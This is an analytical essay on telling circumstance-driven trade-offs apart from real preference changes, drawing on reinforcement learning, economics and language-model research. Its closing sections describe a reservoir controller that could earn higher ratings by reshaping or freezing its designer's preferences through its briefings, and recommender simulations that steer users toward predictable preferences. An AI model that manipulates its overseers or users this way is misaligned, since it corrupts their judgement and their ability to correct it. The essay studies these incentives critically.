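Vamplew and colleagues don't always distinguish trade-offs that shift with circumstances from preferences that change. They see no reason to think that the relationship between the cost of gathering information and the cost of misperceiving something "must be linear or that the relationship will remain fixed over time". But whether a relationship is linear is independent of whether it changes over time. They also propose that an overseer regularly review an agent's behaviour and select a different policy if necessary. A new situation can prompt the same adjustment as an outcome that people dislike, so a record of the adjustments would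 not show whether the situation or the preferences had changed.

The distinction is clearer in the practical guide by Hayes and colleagues, which shares nine authors with the reply. The guide lists five problems with combining objectives into one reward in advance. The fourth is that people may have nonlinear utility functions, which many reinforcement-learning methods can't handle because the rewards no longer add up from step to step. The fifth is that people change their minds. Hayes and colleagues also distinguish changes of mind from changes in how the environment behaves, since the decision problem can stay the same while the preferences outside it change.

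The examples Hayes and colleagues give don't strictly separate changed preferences from changed circumstances. A commuter might want to balance time, cost and comfort differently on a day with an important meeting, so they suggest preparing several policies to choose from. But the meeting is part of the situation, and one utility function could cover days with and without meetings. In discussing military purchasing, they list changes in national priorities alongside changes in technology as reasons to revise a plan. New priorities may well be a preference change, while new technology affects what the money can buy.

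### "Dynamic preferences" in recent experiments

Some recent papers describe any reweighting in response to events as a change in preferences. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents dynamic preference inference, in which an agent infers its own weights as it goes along. The paper introduces the method with the example of a person in a queue for food who is patient at first but cuts in as hunger grows and time runs out.

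In their maze task, an agent has up to 200 steps to reach a goal. It receives separate rewards for progress, time, hazards, energy and meeting a deadline. At random moments, one of three events may occur:

- the remaining time falls by 30%
- new hazards appear
- each step starts to use twice as much energy.

These events change the state or the offered rates, but not what anyone wants from the agent. Success means reaching the goal both before and after an event, and Cao and colleagues calculate the overall return with one fixed set of weights. They also model the changing weights as responses to situational factors such as urgency, risk and scarce energy.

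The method doesn't take input from a person about preferences either. At each step, the agent draws eight candidate sets of weights and picks the set with the highest expected weighted return. If the expected returns were 10 on electricity and 2 on water whatever the weights, the agent would pick weights of 0.9 and 0.1 (a score of 9.2) over 0.1 and 0.9 (a score of 2.8). The reservoir designer wants more weight on water when it is scarce, so weights chosen this way may not match the designer's preferences.

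Cao and colleagues compared their agent with three others. Two learned from fixed scalar rewards, one trained on the overall return and the other on success alone. The third could observe the events and followed handwritten rules for changing its weights.

| Agent | Queue: return | Queue: success | Maze: return | Maze: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward for return | 15.01 | 0.98% | 85.55 | 0.05% |
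| Fixed reward for success | −5.64 | 46.91% | −15.28 | 61.13% |
| Handwritten rules | 14.41 | 49.27% | 40.33 | 62.92% |
| Dynamic preference inference | 10.34 | 39.95% | 30.16 | 59.04% |

In both tasks, each agent with a fixed reward beat dynamic preference inference on the measure that agent was trained for, but the new method did reasonably well on both measures at once. That makes it useful when nobody has decided how much return to give up for success, but it isn't evidence that the preferences had changed. Cao and colleagues do not report the natural comparison, an agent trained on a fixed combination of the two measures. They also found that no fixed weights on the five rewards did well in all conditions, as one would expect if a single nonlinear utility underlay the task.

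Another of their experiments includes an event that is closer to a preference change. A simulated cheetah has to trade speed against effort and energy, and a "speed surge" multiplies the reward for speed by 1.5. The same movement in the same position is then worth more, as if the designer had come to care more about speed. Cao and colleagues compare the surge to a tighter requirement from outside, which an engineer could also record as part of the state. Other events in the experiment halve the remaining time or double the energy cost of movement. Dynamic preference inference succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 53% for an agent that used preset weights for each event, but these figures combine all three kinds of event, so they don't show how well the method copes with a preference change alone.

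Two other papers use similar language. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a controller generates a new "dynamic preference" for each agent at every step from that agent's view of the current situation. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) trains one part of an agent to choose weights for another part, based on the state, to achieve a single high-level goal. The weights may change at every step while the goal stays the same.

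The reverse mismatch occurs in an earlier paper with almost the same title, *Learning What Matters Now* (Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025), which is about search-and-rescue robots. In its opening example, the discovery of a gas leak makes it more urgent to assess a hazard than to check on a victim. A rescue commander would probably have agreed to that priority in advance, so the example describes state-dependence.

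In their experiments, an agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid and must collect three pieces of information, X, Y and Z, in the required order before it reaches a victim. After 1,700 training episodes, the required order switches from X, Y, Z to Y, Z, X, and a route that used to succeed now fails. The grid contains no gas leak or anything else that explains the switch, so it is a preference change by the definition used here.

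Over 100 training runs, Panagopoulos and colleagues' agent completed 65.9% of its missions, compared with 18.5% for a standard learning agent, and took an average of 685 episodes to recover from the switch. These results measure relearning after an unexplained change of instructions. A robot with a gas sensor would face an easier problem, because it could learn during training which order to follow when it detects gas and then switch as soon as it finds a leak.

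## Tests that tell them apart

Answers from a single dry summer can't show whether the designer's exchange rate doubled because the water was low or because the designer's preferences changed. To find out, the engineer can repeat the question once the reservoir has refilled, ask about different water levels on the same day, or ask about a low level before it occurs. A curve fitted to old answers may also help if it predicts new ones. If the engineer has only a log of past choices and can't question anyone, a test from economics can show whether any fixed utility function could explain those choices.

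### Asking again when the state returns

The return test compares the designer's answers in the same state on two dates.

1. With 20 units of electricity and 50 of water, the engineer asks for the exchange rate. The designer answers 1, and the engineer records the answer along with anything else that might affect it.
2. The level falls and the rate rises to 2. The engineer waits until electricity is back at 20 and water at 50.
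3. The engineer asks the same question again.

After the refill, the designer will answer 1 if their preferences stayed fixed and 2 if the coefficient a rose to 4. If the designer had asked for 4 when the level was 30, an answer of 2 after the refill would show that the low level and a preference change had both contributed to the earlier figure.

The test assumes that the whole state has returned, including variables the engineer may not have recorded. If the town has moved its intake pipe so that the supply now fails below 30, the rate at a level of 50 is 2 even though a is still 2. The rate would also be 2 if the pipe had stayed in place and a had risen to 4. Asking about a second level can separate these explanations. At 40, the rate is 4 if the pipe moved and about 2.7 if a rose.

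Refilling the reservoir partway is enough to tell the two explanations apart if the engineer recorded answers while the level was falling. The two designers in the earlier example gave the same 21 weekly answers as the reservoir fell from 50 to 30, but one had fixed preferences and a limit of 10, while the other had no limit and a coefficient that rose to 3. If that coefficient stays at 3 when the reservoir refills to 40, the designer with fixed preferences again answers 1.33, but the other now answers 1.5. At 50, they answer 1 and 1.2.

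Noise can easily hide differences this small. Participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study reversed some of their answers within a single session, so an engineer should ask each question several times on each date and check whether answers change more between dates than they usually do on the same date.

The earlier state may never return, because a drought can outlast the project and a designer who has lived through a water shortage can't go back to being someone who hasn't. The test can also miss a temporary change in preferences. If the designer's preferences shifted during the drought and shifted back afterwards, the rate is 1 on both dates. The preferences may also change only while the reservoir is refilling. The test would then correctly detect a change, but the engineer might wrongly use it to explain the higher rate during the drought.

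### Asking about different states

Suppose the designer manages two similar dams, one with 50 units of water and the other with 30, and each has supplied 20 units of electricity. If the designer gives exchange rates of 1 for the first dam and 2 for the second on the same afternoon, gradual drift in preferences can't explain the difference. Asking for both rates again a year later, at the same levels, also tests for a change in preferences.

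| When the engineer asks | Dam at 50 | Dam at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 2 |
| Second year, if preferences are fixed | 1 | 2 |
| Second year, if a has risen to 4 | 2 | 4 |

Differences along each row come from the state, and differences down each column come from the designer's preferences. With only one year's answers, we could tell that the rate depends on the water level, but not whether the preferences later changed. The comparison assumes that the designer applies the same utility function to both dams. If one supplies a hospital and the other a golf course, the rates could differ for reasons unrelated to the water level.

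With only one dam, the engineer can ask the designer in advance about hypothetical water levels, such as 30 and 14. If the designer gives the same answers when the water falls to those levels, the shift meets the criterion of advance endorsement, and the engineer needn't wait for the reservoir to refill.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the designer may never have seen a nearly empty reservoir. Suppose they predict that they will want a rate of 10 at a level of 14, but ask for 15 when the reservoir falls to that level. While the level is still 14, the engineer can ask what rate the controller should use at 50. If a has risen from 2 to 3, which would explain the rate of 15, the designer should answer 1.5. An answer of 1 suggests that the designer has reconsidered only the low levels, and that the earlier answer about 14 was a poor guess.

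### Checking a fitted curve against new choices

The engineer can also fit a curve to old answers and check whether it predicts later ones without further adjustment. With 20 units of electricity, the reservoir curve with a = 2 and a limit of 10 predicts an exchange rate of about 1.3 when the water level is 40 and 4 when it is 20. It also predicts that, at a level of 40, the designer will release a little water if each unit generates 1.5 units of electricity, but keep it if each unit generates only 1.2.

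A failed prediction can mean that the preferences changed or that the curve was wrong from the start. Suppose the designer asks for 8 at a level of 20, twice the prediction. If *a* has doubled, the rate at 40 will also have doubled, to about 2.7. If the rate at 40 is still 1.3, the curve probably has the wrong shape at low levels. The engineer should check new answers at levels where the curve used to work, and leave some of the old answers out of the fit to measure the curve's errors when the preferences haven't changed.

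The test assumes that a curve fitted in some states is accurate in others. Hudson and colleagues checked this for their own method with simulated drivers choosing routes. They trained a model on some traffic settings, then used it to predict drivers' routes in settings it had not seen. Its predictions were more accurate than those of four other learning methods. The rule linking each setting to the drivers' preferences never changed in the simulation, so the result doesn't show how well such a model would reveal a preference change.

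Refitting the curve every month, or including the date as an input, can make the test useless, because the curve will then follow any change in preferences and still predict well.

### Afriat's theorem

Economists often have to work from shopping records, which list prices and purchases but not exchange rates. They can infer preferences from these purchases, an idea called revealed preference. If a shopper buys one combination of goods when another would have cost no more, they presumably like the one they bought at least as much. If the other would have cost less, they presumably like the one they bought more, because they could have bought the cheaper combination and spent the difference on something extra.

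Suppose a person buys 1 unit of one good and 4 of another, written (1,4), when the prices are 1 and 2. Later the prices are 2 and 1, and the person buys (4,1).

| Prices | Purchase | Cost of (1,4) | Cost of (4,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (1,4) | 9 | 6 |
| (2,1) | (4,1) | 6 | 9 |

At the earlier prices, the person spent 9 on (1,4) when (4,1) cost only 6, so they preferred (1,4). At the later prices, they spent 9 on (4,1) when (1,4) cost only 6, so they preferred (4,1). No fixed utility function can rank each combination above the other.

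The same contradiction could appear in the controller's log. Suppose the goods are electricity and water, in that order. At the earlier prices, each unit of water released generates 2 units of electricity. The designer chooses (1,4), although releasing 3 of the 4 units of water would have given (7,1), which has more electricity than (4,1) and the same amount of water. Later, when giving up half a unit of electricity saves a unit of water, the designer chooses (4,1) over (1,7).

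In a longer record, a contradiction may appear only across a chain of choices, as when a person reveals that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids any chain in which each purchase is revealed to be at least as good as the next, and the last is revealed to be strictly better than the first. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases satisfies this axiom, a fixed, increasing utility function without increasing returns can explain every purchase. If the record violates the axiom, no fixed utility function can explain it for someone who always wants more of something.

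The theorem turns the search for a utility function into arithmetic. For each purchase i, the economist looks for a utility number uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, which stands for the value of one more unit of money. For every pair of purchases i and j, these must satisfy

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of j at i's prices − cost of i at i's prices).

In the example, (4,1) cost 3 less than (1,4) at the earlier prices and 3 more at the later ones. The conditions are therefore u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

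A violation means that no single utility function over the recorded goods fits all the choices. A preference change could cause it, but so could a mistake or an unrecorded change in circumstances, such as a drought between the two purchases.

Someone can pass the test even if their preferences changed. Suppose instead that the person has 6 to spend each time, and buys (1,4) at prices of 2 and 1, then (4,1) at prices of 1 and 2. The other combination would have cost 9 each time, which the person couldn't afford, so the purchases pass the test. Someone with the fixed utility function √x + √y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods, would make these purchases. So would someone whose utility function changed from ln x + 2 ln y to 2 ln x + ln y between the two purchases.

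### Measuring changes in taste for tobacco

Rising incomes make the test weaker still, because a richer shopper can buy combinations they could not afford before, and their earlier choices provide no evidence about those. In the example of the violation, suppose the person has 18 to spend at the later prices and buys (8,2) instead of (4,1). That combination would have cost 12 at the earlier prices, when they spent only 9. The record now passes the test, although the person still favours whichever good is more expensive.

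Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, avoid this problem by estimating what people would have bought with less to spend. They set each period's budget at just enough to buy the previous period's combination at the new prices. In this example that budget is 6, and a person who divided it in the same proportions as their actual budget would buy about (2.7, 0.7). That combination would have cost only 4 at the earlier prices, when the person chose (1,4), so the contradiction reappears.

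Adams and colleagues applied the method to smoking in the United Kingdom between 1980 and 2000, when tobacco became more expensive relative to other goods. They wanted to know how much of the fall in smoking came from higher prices and how much from changing tastes. They used spending surveys, taken every two years, of people who were aged 25 to 35 in 1980, and grouped them by education and by the share of their budget spent on tobacco.

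The test treats a change in taste as if it were a change in price. Someone who comes to like tobacco less behaves as if it carried an extra tax, and someone who comes to like it more behaves as if it were discounted. A computer program then looks for the smallest taste changes that remove every contradiction. In the worked violation, a discount of slightly more than 1 on the first good at the later date is enough. It lowers the good's price from 2 to just below 1, which makes (1,4) more expensive than (4,1), so buying (4,1) no longer contradicts the earlier choice.

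Explaining every group's purchases required some change in taste. Among light and moderate smokers, the better educated had moved away from tobacco significantly further than the less educated. Among heavy smokers, the education groups did not differ significantly, and in several periods explaining the less educated group's purchases required no clear change from their tastes in 1980.

These are estimates of the least change that would explain the data, and the real changes may have been larger. Adams and colleagues also prove that if tastes for one good can vary freely, and people buy a different amount of it in every period, some pattern of taste changes will explain any record. Their method therefore can't test whether taste change is the right explanation.

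It also counts changes in belief as changes in taste. Between surveys in 1984 and 1996, the share of people who said smoking causes heart disease rose from 25.8% to 80.6%. A smoker who had wanted to stay healthy all along, and cut down after learning of the risk, would not have changed their preferences in the sense used here.

### Bank clients before and after the 2008 crisis

Researchers can ask the same people the same question before and after a shock, and measure some of the circumstances that might explain a different answer. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales did this in *Time varying risk aversion* (2018) with clients of a large Italian bank who had answered questions about risk in 2007. An interviewer asked 666 of them the same questions again in June 2009, after the financial crisis (2017 manuscript).

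In one question, clients chose between a 50% chance of winning €10,000 and a guaranteed sum, which the interviewer raised in steps from €100. A client's certainty equivalent is the sum at which they switch to the guaranteed payment. The gamble pays €5,000 on average, so a client whose certainty equivalent is €4,000 has a risk premium of €1,000, the average winnings they would give up for certainty. The premium acts as an exchange rate between expected money and safety.

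The average premium rose from less than €1,000 in 2007 to €2,215 in 2009, and the median rose from €1,000 to €3,500. A second question asked how much risk clients would take with their investments. The share who would accept low returns to avoid any risk rose from 16% to 43%. In the months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, clients whose answers to this question became more cautious sold risky assets at an average of 5.2% a month, compared with 2.1% for the others, though the difference was just short of conventional statistical significance.

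Guiso and colleagues considered four explanations.

A fixed utility function could produce the change if the clients had become poorer, because many such functions make people more cautious as their wealth falls. But the size of a client's losses did not predict the increase in their risk premium. The average premium rose from €649 to €2,260 even among the 295 clients who had lost nothing on their investments. These clients might have had losses elsewhere, so Guiso and colleagues also looked at 184 people who kept all their financial wealth at the bank, and found a similar rise.

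The clients might have expected lower or less secure incomes. Government employees had little reason to fear for their jobs at the time, and retired people had state-backed pensions. Among clients without losses, the premium rose by about €1,600 both for government employees and for everyone else. It rose at least as much for retired people as for those who had not retired.

Pessimism about the stock market does not seem to fully explain why the clients became more risk-averse. The average return they expected from shares fell from 7.3% to 4.5%, but those whose expectations fell further did not become significantly more risk-averse. Of the clients who had described their expectations in 2007, 27% refused to do so in 2009. Those who refused became especially cautious about investments, but their answers about the gamble changed no more than other people's. The gamble has known odds, so beliefs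 about shares should not affect those answers.

The remaining explanation is that fear changed the clients' utility functions. The survey did not measure fear, so Guiso and colleagues ran an experiment with 249 students at Northwestern University to test whether fear could have an effect this large. About half watched five minutes of the horror film *Hostel*, in which a young man is tortured in a basement, before answering the same questions in dollars. The film did not change the students' wealth or prospects.

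The average risk premium was $3,198 for students who watched the film and $2,526 for those who did not. The film raised the premium from $2,124 to $3,256 among students who disliked horror films, but made almost no difference among the rest.

The 2013 working paper reports that the certainty equivalent was 27% lower after the film, while the 2017 manuscript reports that the risk premium was 27% higher. The two results are consistent, because subtracting each premium from $5,000 gives average certainty equivalents of $1,802 and $2,474, and the lower is 27% below the higher. The published article's abstract gives no percentage.

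The experiment shows that a frightening experience can make people more cautious without changing their finances, but not that fear caused the change among the bank's clients. Guiso and colleagues consider the film's effect similar in size to the rise in caution among the clients, but on average it was only about half as large. They also excluded 27 students who stopped watching within the first minute. They expect this to make the estimated effect too small, because the most sensitive students left, but it also means the two groups were no longer strictly random.

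### Fear as a state and as a changed preference

Guiso and colleagues describe fear as causing a "state-contingent increase in the curvature of the utility function", which fits both mechanisms. If the state includes fear, one utility function can cover both frightened and calm people. If it includes only wealth, income and the odds, then the clients ranked the same options differently in the same state, which means their preferences changed.

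Advance endorsement would classify the same caution differently for different clients. One client might have said in 2007 that a crash should make them invest more carefully, even if they lost nothing, so their later caution would be state-dependence. Another might have told their adviser to ignore any panic, which would make their later caution a preference change caused by fear. Few people would agree in advance that a horror film should influence how they invest. A financial crisis is harder to judge because it can both frighten people and teach them about risk.

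In a return test, researchers would question the clients again once they had calmed down. If the clients' risk premiums had returned to 2007 levels, researchers could treat fear as a passing state. Guiso and colleagues could not run this test because the euro crisis followed so soon after 2008. They cite research by Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel on people who lived through the Great Depression, which suggests that such effects can last. Economists could still dispute what a lasting effect shows, since they could count the memory of the crisis as part of the state, and that memory can't be removed to complete the test.

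The evidence doesn't show whether fear changed the utility function. Guiso and colleagues note that fear may instead make bad outcomes more prominent in people's minds. A frightened client would then give too much weight to winning nothing, despite knowing that the odds are even, and would choose the certain sum although they value money exactly as before.

### What language models can infer from past conversations

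An AI assistant with a record of past conversations faces a similar problem when a user asks for something different from last time. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 756 conversation histories that tests whether language models can infer which preference applies. Each history contains eight earlier conversations and a new request that doesn't state the preference. In one, a researcher wants a paper to emphasise classical methods when working with Dr. Chen and computational methods when working with Dr. Park.

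The benchmark has three types of history, with 252 of each:

- **Consistent:** the user has shown the relevant preference before in the same context.
- **Contrastive:** the user has also shown an opposite preference in a different context.
- **Changing:** the user used to have the opposite preference in the same context.

The benchmark separates the two, with contrastive histories corresponding to state-dependence and changing histories to preference change. It also makes them easier to recognise than in practice, because the context is explicit in every request and only one feature of it matters.

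The table gives each model's score, out of 100, for inferring the preference. The score combines how much of the model's answer was correct with how much of the true preference the model found.

| Model | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 48.3 | 46.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.4 | 44.3 | 51.2 |
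| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.8 | 41.3 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 |
| o3-mini | 38.6 | 36.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35.2 | 31.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.5 | 33.2 | 43.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 |

Eight of the ten models did best on the changing histories, and all ten did when they had to write a response that satisfied the preference. DeepSeek-R1's responses, for example, averaged 8.21 out of 10 on changing histories, 7.50 on consistent ones and 7.33 on contrastive ones.

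The models could have produced these results without recognising a change of mind. Kim and colleagues found that the models relied most on recent conversations, and when a user's preference changes, the current one appears later in the history than the old one. A reservoir controller that copied the designer's latest exchange rate would likewise be right after a increased from 2 to 4 at a constant water level, but it would be wrong as soon as the level moved.

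The models' main difficulty was finding the right context. When Kim and colleagues gave the models only the relevant conversations, most scores rose by 20 to 30 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 76.3. The researchers also examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, and 86% used a preference from the wrong context. The scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and the conversations, although checked by people, came from simulated users.

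A newer method, *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), is designed to separate a person's stable traits from the circumstances of each conversation. It compresses the person's past choices into a few codes, drawn from a set shared by all users, and combines these with the current situation to predict what the person will prefer. The paper reports better predictions than earlier methods, with notable gains when the new situation differs from those in the person's history. But the method assumes that the underlying traits are stable, so good predictions in new situations are evidence that it can handle state-dependence but don't show what it would do if the person's preferences changed.

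## Remedies when preferences have changed

Suppose a return test and a question about a second water level show that the reservoir designer's coefficient a has risen from 2 to 4. No gauge measures a, so even with perfect data about the reservoir, the controller would still release a unit of water for 1.5 units of electricity, as the designer used to want. To correct this, the engineer has to update the utility function itself.

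Someone also has to decide whose judgement counts, because the earlier designer and the later one disagree about the same reservoir. Most methods for updating an agent assume that the latest judgement should take precedence, and differ in how the agent learns of it and how quickly it adapts. That assumption becomes risky when the agent can influence the designer.

### Storing policies for many weightings

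Retraining an agent from scratch every time preferences change wastes what it has already learned. *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005) proposes storing policies and reusing them. Each objective has a numeric weight that represents its importance. There are infinitely many possible weightings, but a small number of policies may cover them well, as Natarajan and Tadepalli found in two test problems, one of them network routing.

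Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. The agent learns a policy for the current weights and estimates the total that the policy yields for each objective.
2. When the weights change, the agent stores the policy together with those totals.
3. It applies the new weights to the totals of every stored policy and picks the policy with the highest result.
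4. It continues learning from that policy under the new weights.

The method assumes linear weights, which matters for the reservoir. Suppose the controller has learned three policies, each of which ends every year with the amounts in the table. The last two columns use the relabelled reservoir function, e(w − 10)ᵃ.

| Policy | Electricity | Water | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Utility, a = 2 | Utility, a = 4 |
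|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | 40 | 15 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Balance | 20 | 32 | 23.6 | 28.4 | 9,680 | 4,685,120 |
| Save | 5 | 50 | 18.5 | 36.5 | 8,000 | 12,800,000 |

With linear weights, "generate" is best when electricity has more than half the weight and "save" is best when it has less, so those two policies are enough for any weights. No weights make "balance" the best policy, but the designer wanted it when a was 2. An engineer with a nonlinear utility function can still store policies and switch between them, but must also keep "balance" and compare the policies by utility instead of weighted totals.

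Natarajan and Tadepalli's approach works for small problems in which the agent can keep a table of states. Abels and colleagues extended it to agents that learn from images with neural networks. Their conditioned network takes the weights as an input and predicts a separate total for each objective, so one network can serve many weightings. It learns from each stored experience twice, once under the current weights to adapt to them, and once under weights picked at random from those it has met before, to avoid forgetting them.

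The stored experiences can also cause trouble. After a long period in which electricity mattered most, an agent's memory will contain little about saving water. Abels and colleagues therefore added a second memory that keeps whole episodes, however old, with widely differing totals.

They tested the agents in Minecart, a simulated task in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and uses fuel. The weights changed either abruptly, every 50,000 steps, or continually, moving towards a new random target every ten episodes. The table gives each agent's regret, or how far its weighted return fell short of the best possible. All three agents used the second memory.

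| Agent | Abrupt changes: whole run | Abrupt changes: last 250,000 steps | Continual changes: whole run | Continual changes: last 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, retrained for the current weights | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.430 | 0.319 |
| A store of separate networks | 0.191 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.709 |
| Conditioned network | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.219 | 0.064 |

The store of separate networks, which is closest to the 2005 method, did well after abrupt changes but badly under continual ones. When the weights kept changing, no network had time to learn accurate totals. The agent then kept old policies whose value it had overestimated and discarded newer ones it had judged more accurately.

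In Minecart the weights stand for the prices of ore and fuel. An owner who only wants money could keep the same utility function when prices change, so the experiment doesn't strictly involve a preference change. The agent adapts the same way whether prices or preferences change, because it receives the new weights directly. But when a designer's preferences change, somebody first has to find out what the new ones are.

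### Asking the designer again

Hayes and colleagues describe a "review and adjust" process in which the user watches what the agent does and selects a different policy if the current one no longer suits them. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose that the agent do the reviewing. The agent starts with a default policy or one that suited the same user before. After each run, it observes the user's reaction, such as a facial expression or a sound, and estimates which objective caused any displeasure. It then selects another stored policy or takes a small step towards one. The utility function may be linear or include thresholds and strict priorities.

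This spares the user from answering questions, but a reaction contains little information. A frown at a release of water could mean that the designer's preferences have changed, that the reservoir is low, or that the designer is tired. Harland and colleagues want the agent to use context to interpret reactions, but their paper is a proposal without experiments. They acknowledge that the agent adjusts only after it has done something the user dislikes, and suggest that it should then explain itself and make amends for any harm.

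Explicit questions are slower but more informative. If the engineer knows that the supply still fails below 10, a single exchange rate is enough to update the whole reservoir curve:

a = rate × (w − 10)/e.

If the designer answers 2 at 20 units of electricity and 50 of water, then a = 2 × 40/20 = 4. The controller then has the designer's new rate at every level, including levels the designer wasn't asked about. Repeating this kind of elicitation doesn't require the weights to be linear.

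The interval between questions limits how outdated the controller's coefficient can become. If a drifts upwards by 1% a week, asking every ten weeks leaves the coefficient at most about 10% too low.

### Discounting old comparisons

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which people say which of two responses they prefer, so there is no short formula with a coefficient to update. A standard assumption is that the probability of preferring one response depends on how much higher its reward is than the other's. Direct preference optimisation uses this assumption to train the language model on the comparisons without first building a separate reward model. It gives a comparison from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, so if preferences have changed, the old answers look like errors in the data.

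Son and colleagues keep the old comparisons but give them less influence. If T is the current time step and t is the step at which someone made a comparison, its weight in training is

γ^(T − t − 1),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the latest step has a weight of 1 and one made 50 steps earlier has a weight of about 0.08.

Suppose the data cover 100 steps with the same number of comparisons at each step, and preferences changed at step 81. Without discounting, comparisons that reflect the new preferences make up 20% of the total weight. With γ = 0.95, they make up about 65%.

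Son and colleagues tested discounting with Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on data with simulated preference drift. In one test, one reward model labelled the comparisons before a certain step and another labelled those after it. When the two models' labels differed on most comparisons and the switch came late, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20% over methods that ignore time. When preferences had not changed, it did as well as the ordinary method.

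In another test, opinions moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting reached over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the ordinary methods. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference. One possible reason is that the model had to answer for a date later than any in its training data, and a date alone doesn't indicate which way opinions are moving.

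The right value of γ depends on how much preferences drift. In a simplified setting, where the model's scores are linear in d numerical features of a response, Son and colleagues prove a bound on the expected loss by choosing

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)),

where B is a known upper limit on the total drift. With 8 features, 100 steps and a drift of 2, this gives 0.95. If the drift is four times as large, it gives 0.9, so the method forgets about twice as fast. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For problems with fixed rewards, standard methods need only four times as much.

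The method has no weights on separate objectives, so it doesn't require people's trade-offs to be linear. The linear features appear only in the proof. But its results come entirely from simulated drift, and real changes in opinion may be less orderly than a switch between two reward models.

### Putting preferences into the state

An agent could plan for changes in preferences instead of waiting for them. Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa (2023), in *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences*, combine the environment's state with the current preferences and model how both change. The agent explores states and preferences together during training and learns a policy that depends on both. Fixed preferences are then a special case of this model.

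For the reservoir, the enlarged state would consist of the amounts of electricity and water and the coefficient a. The engineer would also supply a rule for how a changes, such as a rise of 1% a week. The controller could then learn what to do at a = 3 before the designer's preferences reach that value. This approach does not require linear weights, since a is a coefficient in a nonlinear function.

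Accrued reward records what the agent has obtained, whereas a records how the designer judges it. Adding a to the state therefore doesn't settle whether to use this year's value of a or next year's to score the water that the controller saves today. If the controller's actions can affect a, a planner with an accurate model of the designer will also discover that they can.

### Gaining by shifting or freezing preferences

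Suppose the controller also writes the designer's monthly briefing and is rewarded according to how satisfied the designer says they are. Reassuring briefings might lead the designer to care less about water. The controller could then run the reservoir lower and still receive high ratings. An engineer who regularly asked the designer for new exchange rates would record each shift and adjust the controller to match.

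Tying the controller permanently to the designer's original answers removes that reward for changing them. But if a designer who comes to care more about water is likely to override the controller, the controller can score better by keeping the designer from changing their mind. As Bob's example showed, one scoring rule can reward a system for converting someone, and another can reward it for keeping them converted.

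In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans removes some of these incentives. A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a ten-step persuasion campaign, and has no reason to accept a loss now for a gain much later. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for simple problems with two sets of preferences, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the person's average rating would eventually be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead and maximises current ratings will make the change.

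But short planning horizons are also risky. Clickbait can raise a user's engagement today and make them distrust all recommendations later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, while one that plans further may avoid it because it accounts for the later loss. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is safe in general.

Retraining on new answers doesn't necessarily help either. A converted Bob will ask for more of the same, so the new training data will reinforce what the system is already doing.

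### The 2022 recommender simulations

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated how recommendations might change people's preferences. They represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle, with most users starting near 130 degrees. At each step, a recommender offered a selection of content, and the user usually chose something close to their current preference. The user's preference then shifted towards those that the offered content would satisfy more easily.

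Users became more predictable near certain directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long run. The simulation also included random recommendations to roughly approximate "natural" shifts, the researchers' term for how preferences would shift without a recommender.

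Finally, they trained versions of both recommenders with a different goal. This goal gave equal weight to how well the chosen content suited the user's preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The table shows how all four recommenders scored on each measure.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after natural shifts |
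|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, combined goal | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, combined goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender obtained the most engagement by driving users towards one part of the circle. Judged by their initial preferences, the content it led them to choose had slightly negative value. With the combined goal, long-run engagement fell by about 30%, but the other two scores rose sharply. The rise shows that a recommender can learn to satisfy the combined goal, but not that the goal captures what is good for users.

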